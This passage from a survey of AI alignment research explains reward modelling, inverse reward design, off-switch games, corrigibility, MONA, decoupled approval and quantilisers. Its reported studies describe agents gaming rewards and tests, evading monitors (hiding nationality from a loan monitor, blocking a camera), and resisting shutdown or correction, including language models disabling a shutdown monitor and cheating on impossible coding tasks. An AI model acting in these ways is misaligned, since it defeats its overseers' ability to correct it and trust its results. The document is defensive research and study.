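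Leike and colleagues suggest using previously trained agents to help a person judge a new agent's work, which they call recursive reward modelling. Without such help, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read and assess every draft in full. Assistant agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. These tasks are easier than writing the novel, so the person can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling and then judge the novel with their help. The novel-writing agent could then help a person judge work on a harder task.

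This would satisfy Christiano's condition if the person and the assistants together always knew more than the agent they were judging, but nobody has established that they would. An assistant's mistakes could grow from one level to the next. If the person forgets to assign some aspect of the novel to any assistant, the new agent may also push that aspect in an arbitrary direction, much as optimisation drove down the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

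### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat a reward written by hand as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what designers want in those environments, but poor evidence of what they want when an agent encounters something those environments do not contain.

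In symbols, the probability that a designer would write a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β*V*),

where *V* is the value, according to the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β is higher the better the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent considers many candidates for the intended reward and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is, given what the designer wrote.

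The paper's main example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Its designer, Alice, never thinks of lava, and the training maps have none. Suppose she writes a reward of 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass, which leaves lava at 0. The reward she intended could be the one she wrote, or one that is identical except that it gives −50 for each square of lava. *V* is the same for both because it depends only on behaviour in the lava-free training maps, so what Alice wrote gives the robot no reason to favour either.

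The robot then faces a new map with two routes to the target.

| Route | Reward if lava costs nothing | Reward if lava costs 50 a square | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: 2 squares of dirt, 2 of lava | 8 | −92 | −92 |
| Detour: 7 squares of dirt | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava. A cautious planner takes the detour because its worst case is better. Caution matters as well as uncertainty, because a robot that started out 99 percent sure that lava was harmless and maximised the average reward would take the direct route, which would be worth 7 on average.

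The same inference can prevent some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors always agreed about the terrain during training, so the robot could not tell which one Alice's reward should depend on. On the new map, the sensors disagreed about some squares. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

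Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Inverse reward design still made the robot less likely to enter lava. The method worked less well when Alice based her reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

This is a general solution because it works even if nobody has thought of lava. However, a robot that avoids whatever its designers never considered will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will work better than always staying away. "Worst case" is also ambiguous. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that a planner can apply it to each state or to the whole route, or compare rewards with those of some reference behaviour, and these choices can lead to different plans.

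A more serious limit is that the candidates must include the intended reward or something close to it. The method also assumes that the written reward worked in training. It would not have helped with CoastRunners, where the lagoon was part of the game that the researchers trained on. An agent that assumed they had chosen a suitable reward for that game would have inferred that they wanted it to go in circles.

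### The off-switch game

Inverse reward design needs no further input from Alice once she has written the reward, whereas an assistance game keeps the person involved. The person and the agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind assistance games: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

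An agent like this may have a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the agent waits, a perfectly informed person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The agent therefore does best by deferring, even though nobody has told it to value its off switch.

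In general, if *U* is the action's unknown value to the person, the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person decides rationally, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be good and might be bad. However, the incentive disappears as the agent becomes certain.

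| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A small incentive to defer is fragile because people make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. An agent that is 60 percent sure should still defer, since deferring is worth 5.3. An agent that is 99 percent sure should act, because acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth only about 9.4. At 99 percent, any error rate above about 2 percent removes the incentive.

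Sometimes an agent should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. But an agent that is wrongly confident about what people want will also override competent adults. Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

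Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the theorem also depends on the agent valuing information, which not every rational agent does. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it. Neth also gives an example in which an assistant is 90 percent sure that its user would like a certain hotel. If there is a chance of just over 1.2 percent that the user's answer is misleading, it is better for the assistant to book without asking.

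*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent with private information may sometimes avoid being switched off even if the person is perfectly rational. The person can decide only on what they see, and the agent may know that this will lead them to the wrong choice. Letting the two communicate does not always help, and limited communication can even make the agent defer less. Uncertainty about what the person wants is still important. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the agent will keep its off switch working only if it has this uncertainty, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will.

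### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the person's preferences only by offering them the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

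Suppose an agent has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely goals. It would score 100 points by fully pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by pursuing a compromise. People would score 60 without it, because they are less capable but know which goal is right. If those are the only options, the agent should let people switch it off. But it can also keep itself running, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then score nearly 100. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has learned which goal is right.

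This would do no harm if the agent ended up with the right goal. But the goals it considers may not include what people really want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI determined to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It does not know the colour and is eager to ask. Nothing people do can teach it that they do not want paperclips, because it never considers that possibility.

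Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and is a leading advocate of assistance games. Russell replied that the paperclip example requires designers to rule out every reasonable goal from the start, because an agent that begins with a broad range of possible goals and updates on evidence should never become certain of such a wrong one. He argued that if the agent's final goal differed from the right one by only 0.1 percent, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. He added that continuing to watch people is itself an action, so an agent unsure whether they would allow it should ask, unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless.

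Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and then it maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. He believes this average would be far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to write down. If somebody found a rule that worked, the agent would be safe because it had the right goal, but it still would not let anyone edit the rule.

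According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no further evidence would correct. If it could, its uncertainty would protect people while it is still learning from them, but not from a permanent error in how it interprets them, which is the kind of error an off switch is meant for. Temporary protection could still be valuable if agents remain far from having learned everything that human behaviour can teach them, since designers could use that time to improve the learning rule.

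Russell's remark about the 0.1 percent is weaker than it looks. It holds if the error does people little harm when the agent follows its best plan. The results on hackable proxies show that a reward can be nearly right in most situations while the plan that scores highest on it is still very bad for people.

### AssistanceZero

MIRI has also objected that nobody knows how to build an assistance game into modern AI training. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, combine neural networks with an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, used this combination in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which adapted AlphaZero to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft.

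Only the person sees a blueprint of the house. The person and the assistant share a reward of +1 for every correct change to the blocks and −1 for every incorrect one. Earlier experiments with assistance games involved around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly. Early in training, the assistant, which does not know the blueprint, usually placed the wrong block and lost a point, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

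AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. Its neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action from everything that has happened so far. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the results of different moves, and the assistant picks a move that does well given its predictions about the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted what the builder would do next, as code-completion tools do, and the other had extra training on examples from an expert human assistant. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated human builder.

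| Assistant | House completed (%) | Actions by the builder | Share built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and after the person removed a single block, it removed the other excess blocks.

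This is good evidence that assistance games can work with neural networks and a very large number of goals. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by reward modelling, which they considered hard to apply to this task, so the experiment does not show which method is better. It also does not address Yudkowsky's main concern, because the designers had already defined what it means to want a house. The assistant only had to find out which blueprint from a known collection the person wanted, and the training program could calculate the true reward exactly.

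Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to language models. The assistant would talk to a simulated user who has a hidden task, and afterwards a second language model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. Deceiving the simulated user would earn no reward, which is an improvement on training with users' ratings. But the judge and the hidden tests are also proxies, and agents have learned to exploit both.

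### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, a proposal that *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes at length. They note that many measurable quantities could serve as rewards, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate. They think maximising even one of these might be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, but would not give users an agent they could direct towards whatever they wanted.

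They therefore suggest that a neural network should choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam results if they want to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward in response. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of independent learning. Silver said in an interview that a system like this would change course if making too many paperclips began to distress people, though he added that getting it right would take an enormous amount of research.

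Byrnes objects that a capable agent could exploit every one of these signals. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction as another signal does not help, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting it. If every possible mixture of 100 signals is dangerous to maximise, no method of choosing a mixture will make the agent safe.

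In Silver and Sutton's proposal, as in ordinary reward modelling, the system ultimately optimises approval, so forced approval counts as success. In an assistance game, by contrast, the user's feedback is only evidence about the reward. An agent that forces the user to approve has learned nothing about what the user wants and has probably done something the user hates. Assistance games avoid rewarding forced approval only if the agent correctly models how feedback relates to what people want, so the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky applies here too.

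Byrnes's argument is about agents far more capable than today's. A fitness assistant that can only send messages has few ways to exploit a step count, so adjustable rewards may work well for it. Byrnes also considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. This would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that makes Silver and Sutton's agents attractive.

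### A field of reward function design

Byrnes thinks the underlying problem is neglect of reward design. A long textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes has called for a field of reward function design, whose central question would be what reward, written as code, could produce a highly capable agent that cares about people.

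Human social instincts are the main reason to think that an answer exists. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns by reinforcement, with innate rewards for things like eating when hungry and innate penalties for things like pain. Yet most people come to care about others for their own sake. Byrnes infers that something in the brain's reward function makes kindness and following norms feel good in themselves, and suggests that researchers find out what it is and try to copy it.

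Part of the answer may be that human rewards respond to thoughts as well as to behaviour. A developer can penalise an agent only for the lies that somebody detects, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught. But a person can feel bad about a friend's suffering without seeing it or being watched. Byrnes hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people from direct contact with them, then applies what it has learned whenever they come to mind. It stops updating this recognition when nobody is there, so people do not gradually learn that harming absent friends brings no penalty.

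An artificial version of these human instincts would need a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking, which would require reading its internal activity. This is risky with current methods, since Wong and colleagues found that agents can learn to exploit the systematic mistakes of the monitors that train them. The instincts are also an imperfect model, because people who have them have often treated outsiders with great cruelty. Nobody yet knows how this part of the brain works. Byrnes has hypotheses but no design, and accepts that there may be no reward function that would work, or none that anyone could build in practice.

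Another reason to doubt that any single reward function can be enough is that what an agent ends up wanting also depends on how it learns. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and Leike and colleagues warn that too little exploration alone may keep an agent from behaving as intended. More training brings an agent's motives closer to the reward, but if the reward contains errors, the agent also learns to exploit them. Byrnes sees some promise in stopping training before the agent learns the errors. Its designers would then have to hope that the rough idea of the goal it had formed by that point still made sense in new situations.

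## Removing the incentive to misbehave

Another family of general solutions is meant to remove the agent's incentive to misbehave in particular ways, even if its objective is wrong. The agent can still rewrite its reward function or block its off switch, but its designers design its training so that it would gain nothing by doing so.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues, who devised the grid of rocks and diamonds, analyse such arrangements with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and what it is trying to increase. In the diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another.

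In a small example diagram, a square for the agent's action has arrows to two circles, one for the next state of the world and one for the reward function that will then apply. Both circles have arrows to a diamond for the next reward. The agent can therefore increase its reward either by improving the state of the world, as its designers want, or by changing how the state is scored.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If designers remove the arrow from the future reward function to the reward, the agent has no incentive to change the reward function, however capable it is. The agent could still change the reward function, because the arrow from its action to the reward function remains.

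A path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing its reward function, even if the diagram contains a path. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that the rule is sound and complete, meaning that it never misses an incentive and that every path it picks out corresponds to a real incentive in at least one environment with that diagram. The proof assumes that the diagram is correct, so the rule can miss an incentive if designers leave out an arrow that exists in reality.

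### Judging plans by the present reward function

One way to remove the arrow is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) be the reward for state *S*ₜ under the reward function Θₜ in force at step *t*. An ordinary agent choosing a plan at step *k* maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. The modified agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) instead. It scores every future state with its current reward function, so rewriting that function does not improve the score.

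In a new version of the grid, the designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on special tiles that change the two rewards. The modified agent's behaviour depends on whether it takes into account that a new reward function would change how it acts later.

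| Agent | Treatment of future changes | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Counts the extra reward they would bring | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Modified, plans for changes | Expects them to make it stop collecting rocks | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Modified, ignores changes | Plans as if it will always have its present goal | Leaves the tiles alone, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

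An agent that plans for changes to its reward function protects a mistaken goal from correction, as Byrnes fears. One that ignores such changes allows correction but has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Designers have to decide whether allowing correction or preventing accidental damage matters more.

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to look more cooperative. The method also leaves the agent free to tamper with the information the reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own camera image, and the current reward function would count them.

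Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the image. An agent that has faked a diamond may still believe, correctly, that no diamond is there. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately. None of these changes corrects a bad reward function, so the boat in CoastRunners would keep circling in the lagoon.

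### Judging one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for agents that learn from feedback they could corrupt. A supervisor scores each action for its overall desirability, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

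Decoupled approval lets an agent learn about an action without taking it, as does the decoupled feedback that can expose a corrupted reward. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the answer only to update how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

Suppose an agent can collect an apple, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. With ordinary feedback, the apple scores 1 and the button 10, so training favours the button. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and presses the button half the time. The button adds an average of 5 points to the score, whichever action the question is about. The apple then scores 6 on average and the button 5, so training favours the apple.

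Uesato and colleagues proved that this works in general if tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action can raise its own score more than the scores of other actions, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good.

Tests of the method used a three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the feedback, so an agent could corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. The table gives results for agents trained with policy gradients, a standard way to update a network, and for three agents trained on rewards.

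| Feedback | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6 | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Penalising detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector.

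These figures are averages over two training runs. The approval scores came from a network already trained on the true reward, so the experiment assumed an excellent supervisor. Human supervisors would also have to judge actions whose results they never see.

Most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for the blocks.

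### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops this effect into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent does something early that earns it undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow, so it reinforces such preparations even if nobody understands them. MONA credits an action only with

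immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem, so thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a reward of 0.9. The agent's code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier.

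Farquhar and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. But it does have an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by misleading the overseer.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. The first was a coding task like the one above, with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. They told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. In ten runs with each method, the ordinarily trained agent learned to write trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

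In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and made a decision from its summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

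The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because its summaries conveyed nationality in ways the monitor did not catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not change.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also worked on an agent that started out blocking the camera every time, so it can remove an existing exploit as well as prevent an agent from discovering one.

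All three environments were small, and the researchers designed them to allow multi-step hacking. The results show that the method can work with the same feedback that causes misbehaviour in ordinary training, but not how it would perform on long commercial tasks.

### The cost of foresight the overseer lacks

A MONA agent cannot easily learn a good plan that its overseer does not recognise as good. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first looked like a blunder to top players, who later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have discouraged it. In Go this would only weaken play, because there is no proxy reward to exploit. With an imperfect reward, however, a baffling plan that scores well may be either brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

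How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval perfectly predicts the future reward under that policy. If the approval instead predicts how well an expert would do from then on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore outperform imitation, which can at best match the expert. In the box-pushing grid, adding random errors to the approval made the fully short-sighted agent less reliable, though optimising over a few more steps could restore good performance without hacking.

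Designers might try to improve the approval by basing it on observed outcomes. The researchers tested this in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made the decision, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality. Approval based on outcomes gives the agent the same incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding task, an agent could still write code tailored to the tests it had just written. Designers therefore need to make each step small enough to judge, which may be difficult when agents are very capable. An agent trained with MONA could also still carry out a multi-step exploit if the preparation for it happened to earn approval for some other reason.

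Farquhar and colleagues think monitoring and patching are usually enough for today's systems, so they do not recommend MONA for them. MONA is for cases where designers would not notice the problem, whereas corrigibility research is about ensuring that designers can still correct or replace the agent.

### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this problem using an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a value, that would make the agent do the following:

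- shut down when someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it or cause anyone else to press it
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

They rejected penalties for interfering with the button because the agent would still have a reason to look for interference that the penalties did not cover, as in Arbital's series of shutdown patches. They compared the penalties to a cooling element added to fix a toaster that burns bread.

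The obvious alternative is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 30 percent chance that its programmers will press the button. The agent could manipulate them to lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but either manipulation would reduce the value of continuing to 95.

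| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Discourage pressing | Encourage pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 130 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

Soares and colleagues proved that this happens in general. The agent will accept a loss to prevent shutdown if shutdown is worth too little, or to cause it if shutdown is worth too much. An agent that cannot press the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone if shutdown and continuing are worth the same.

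Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already shown how to equalise them without knowing the details of the agent's goal. If the agent is shut down, its utility becomes

original utility − average utility if shut down + average utility if not shut down,

where both averages cover outcomes with the same history up to that point. If shutdown was originally worth 0 and continuing 100, the compensation is 100. Armstrong proved that before the button is pressed or left alone, the agent's decisions no longer depend on how likely a press is. It therefore has no reason to spend anything on changing that likelihood.

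An indifferent agent also does not prepare for shutdown. For example, a robot would start carrying a heavy load even if it knew that someone was about to switch it off and make it drop the load. It also has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the agent to want to preserve the switch and its function, even if the agent can modify itself.

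Armstrong identified further weaknesses. If the agent becomes certain that somebody will press the button, or that nobody will, calculating the compensation may involve dividing zero by zero. An agent that rewrites itself might keep the compensation but change other values in ways that defeat the compensation's purpose. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all five requirements.

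### Constructing a goal that accepts correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards and can shut themselves down or permanently replace their rewards with a very high constant. It proves that no single reward function makes such agents meet all five requirements in every environment of this kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

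The strongest recent proposal, Hudson's (2025) *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and other corrections. The method optimises one step at a time, so the impossibility result about sums of rewards does not directly apply. It first lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, so disabling the shutdown button or deceiving its programmers would waste effort. It then removes the agent's reason to refuse.

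It does this by rewarding each action according to how well the original goal would be expected to do if the agent took that action and refused all corrections. The agent receives this reward even if it accepts them, along with a small bonus δ for accepting:

new reward = predicted value if refusing + δ (if accepting).

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a tile to reach its target and may receive a shutdown request on that tile. It can first take a detour to press a button that prevents such requests. Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 10, the detour lowers this to 8, and a request arrives half the time. With δ = 0.1, the values are as follows.

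| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refusing any shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accepting any shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The transformed agent goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown. It gains nothing by causing a shutdown request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

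Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent has no incentive to avoid corrections sent through a designated channel. Until the first request arrives, the agent performs as well on the original goal as an agent that has that goal. The proof assumes that the original goal's survival is not itself part of that goal, and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. Under the same conditions, no other corrigible goal does better.

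In a gridworld based on this example, the transformation usually produced the intended behaviour, while ordinary training, extra rewards for shutdown and forced acceptance almost never did. In a second gridworld, where a correction would change which fruit the agent picked, a large reward for accepting corrections worked about as well overall as the transformation, but it sometimes led the agent to seek out corrections.

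Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, which they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 percent of runs with the ordinary goal and in 1 percent when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still cheated in 92 percent of runs with the transformed goal, and the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. The transformation makes agents easier to correct without making them behave better, so designers would still need to find and fix the cheating.

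This experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows that models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not that training would instil one. A goal learned in training could misgeneralise. Hudson argues that short-sighted goals may be a natural default because an agent needs some training signal to learn long-term ones, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

The method also depends on a good prediction of what would happen if the agent refused correction. It does not discourage ways of blocking corrections that lose the agent no reward, so designers must ensure that every kind of interference reduces its reward at least slightly. An extension covers agents that build other agents, but the proof assumes that designers can identify which actions create incorrigible ones. Even a fully corrigible agent may do serious damage before anyone corrects it. It will also accept a harmful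 change if the change comes through the designated channel.

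## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Designers can accept that an agent's objective is imperfect and limit how hard the agent pursues it, which reduces the damage it does before anyone corrects it. Taylor and colleagues call this approach mild optimisation. The agent should achieve its goal fairly well, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent with a flawed proxy objective did the most good when it stopped optimising partway.

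Setting a modest target does not limit how hard the agent optimises. Suppose designers ask for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent certainty. The first plan the agent considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and that plan meets the target. Designers therefore have to restrict how the agent chooses among plans, as well as how much it has to achieve.

### Quantilisers

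Jessica Taylor proposed limiting optimisation with a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the base probabilities. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution includes.

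Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*, so the quantiliser divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. For every action, therefore,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now suppose each action also has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), zero or more, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

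Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 causes it at most one time in ten thousand. A maximiser has no such limit, because it takes the disastrous action every time if that action has the highest score.

This is a general solution because the designers do not have to know which actions are disastrous, or why. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. A quantiliser is also unlikely to hand its work over to a maximiser, as long as doing so is rare in the base distribution.

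The proof requires that the hidden effects be costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if they can also be benefits of any size. Suppose the base distribution takes an action with 1,000 points of hidden harm 1% of the time, and an action with 1,000 points of hidden benefit equally often. The two cancel out, so the base distribution does no harm on average. If the harmful action has the highest score, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 always takes it, and the benefit no longer offsets the harm.

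### Long sequences and unsafe starting points

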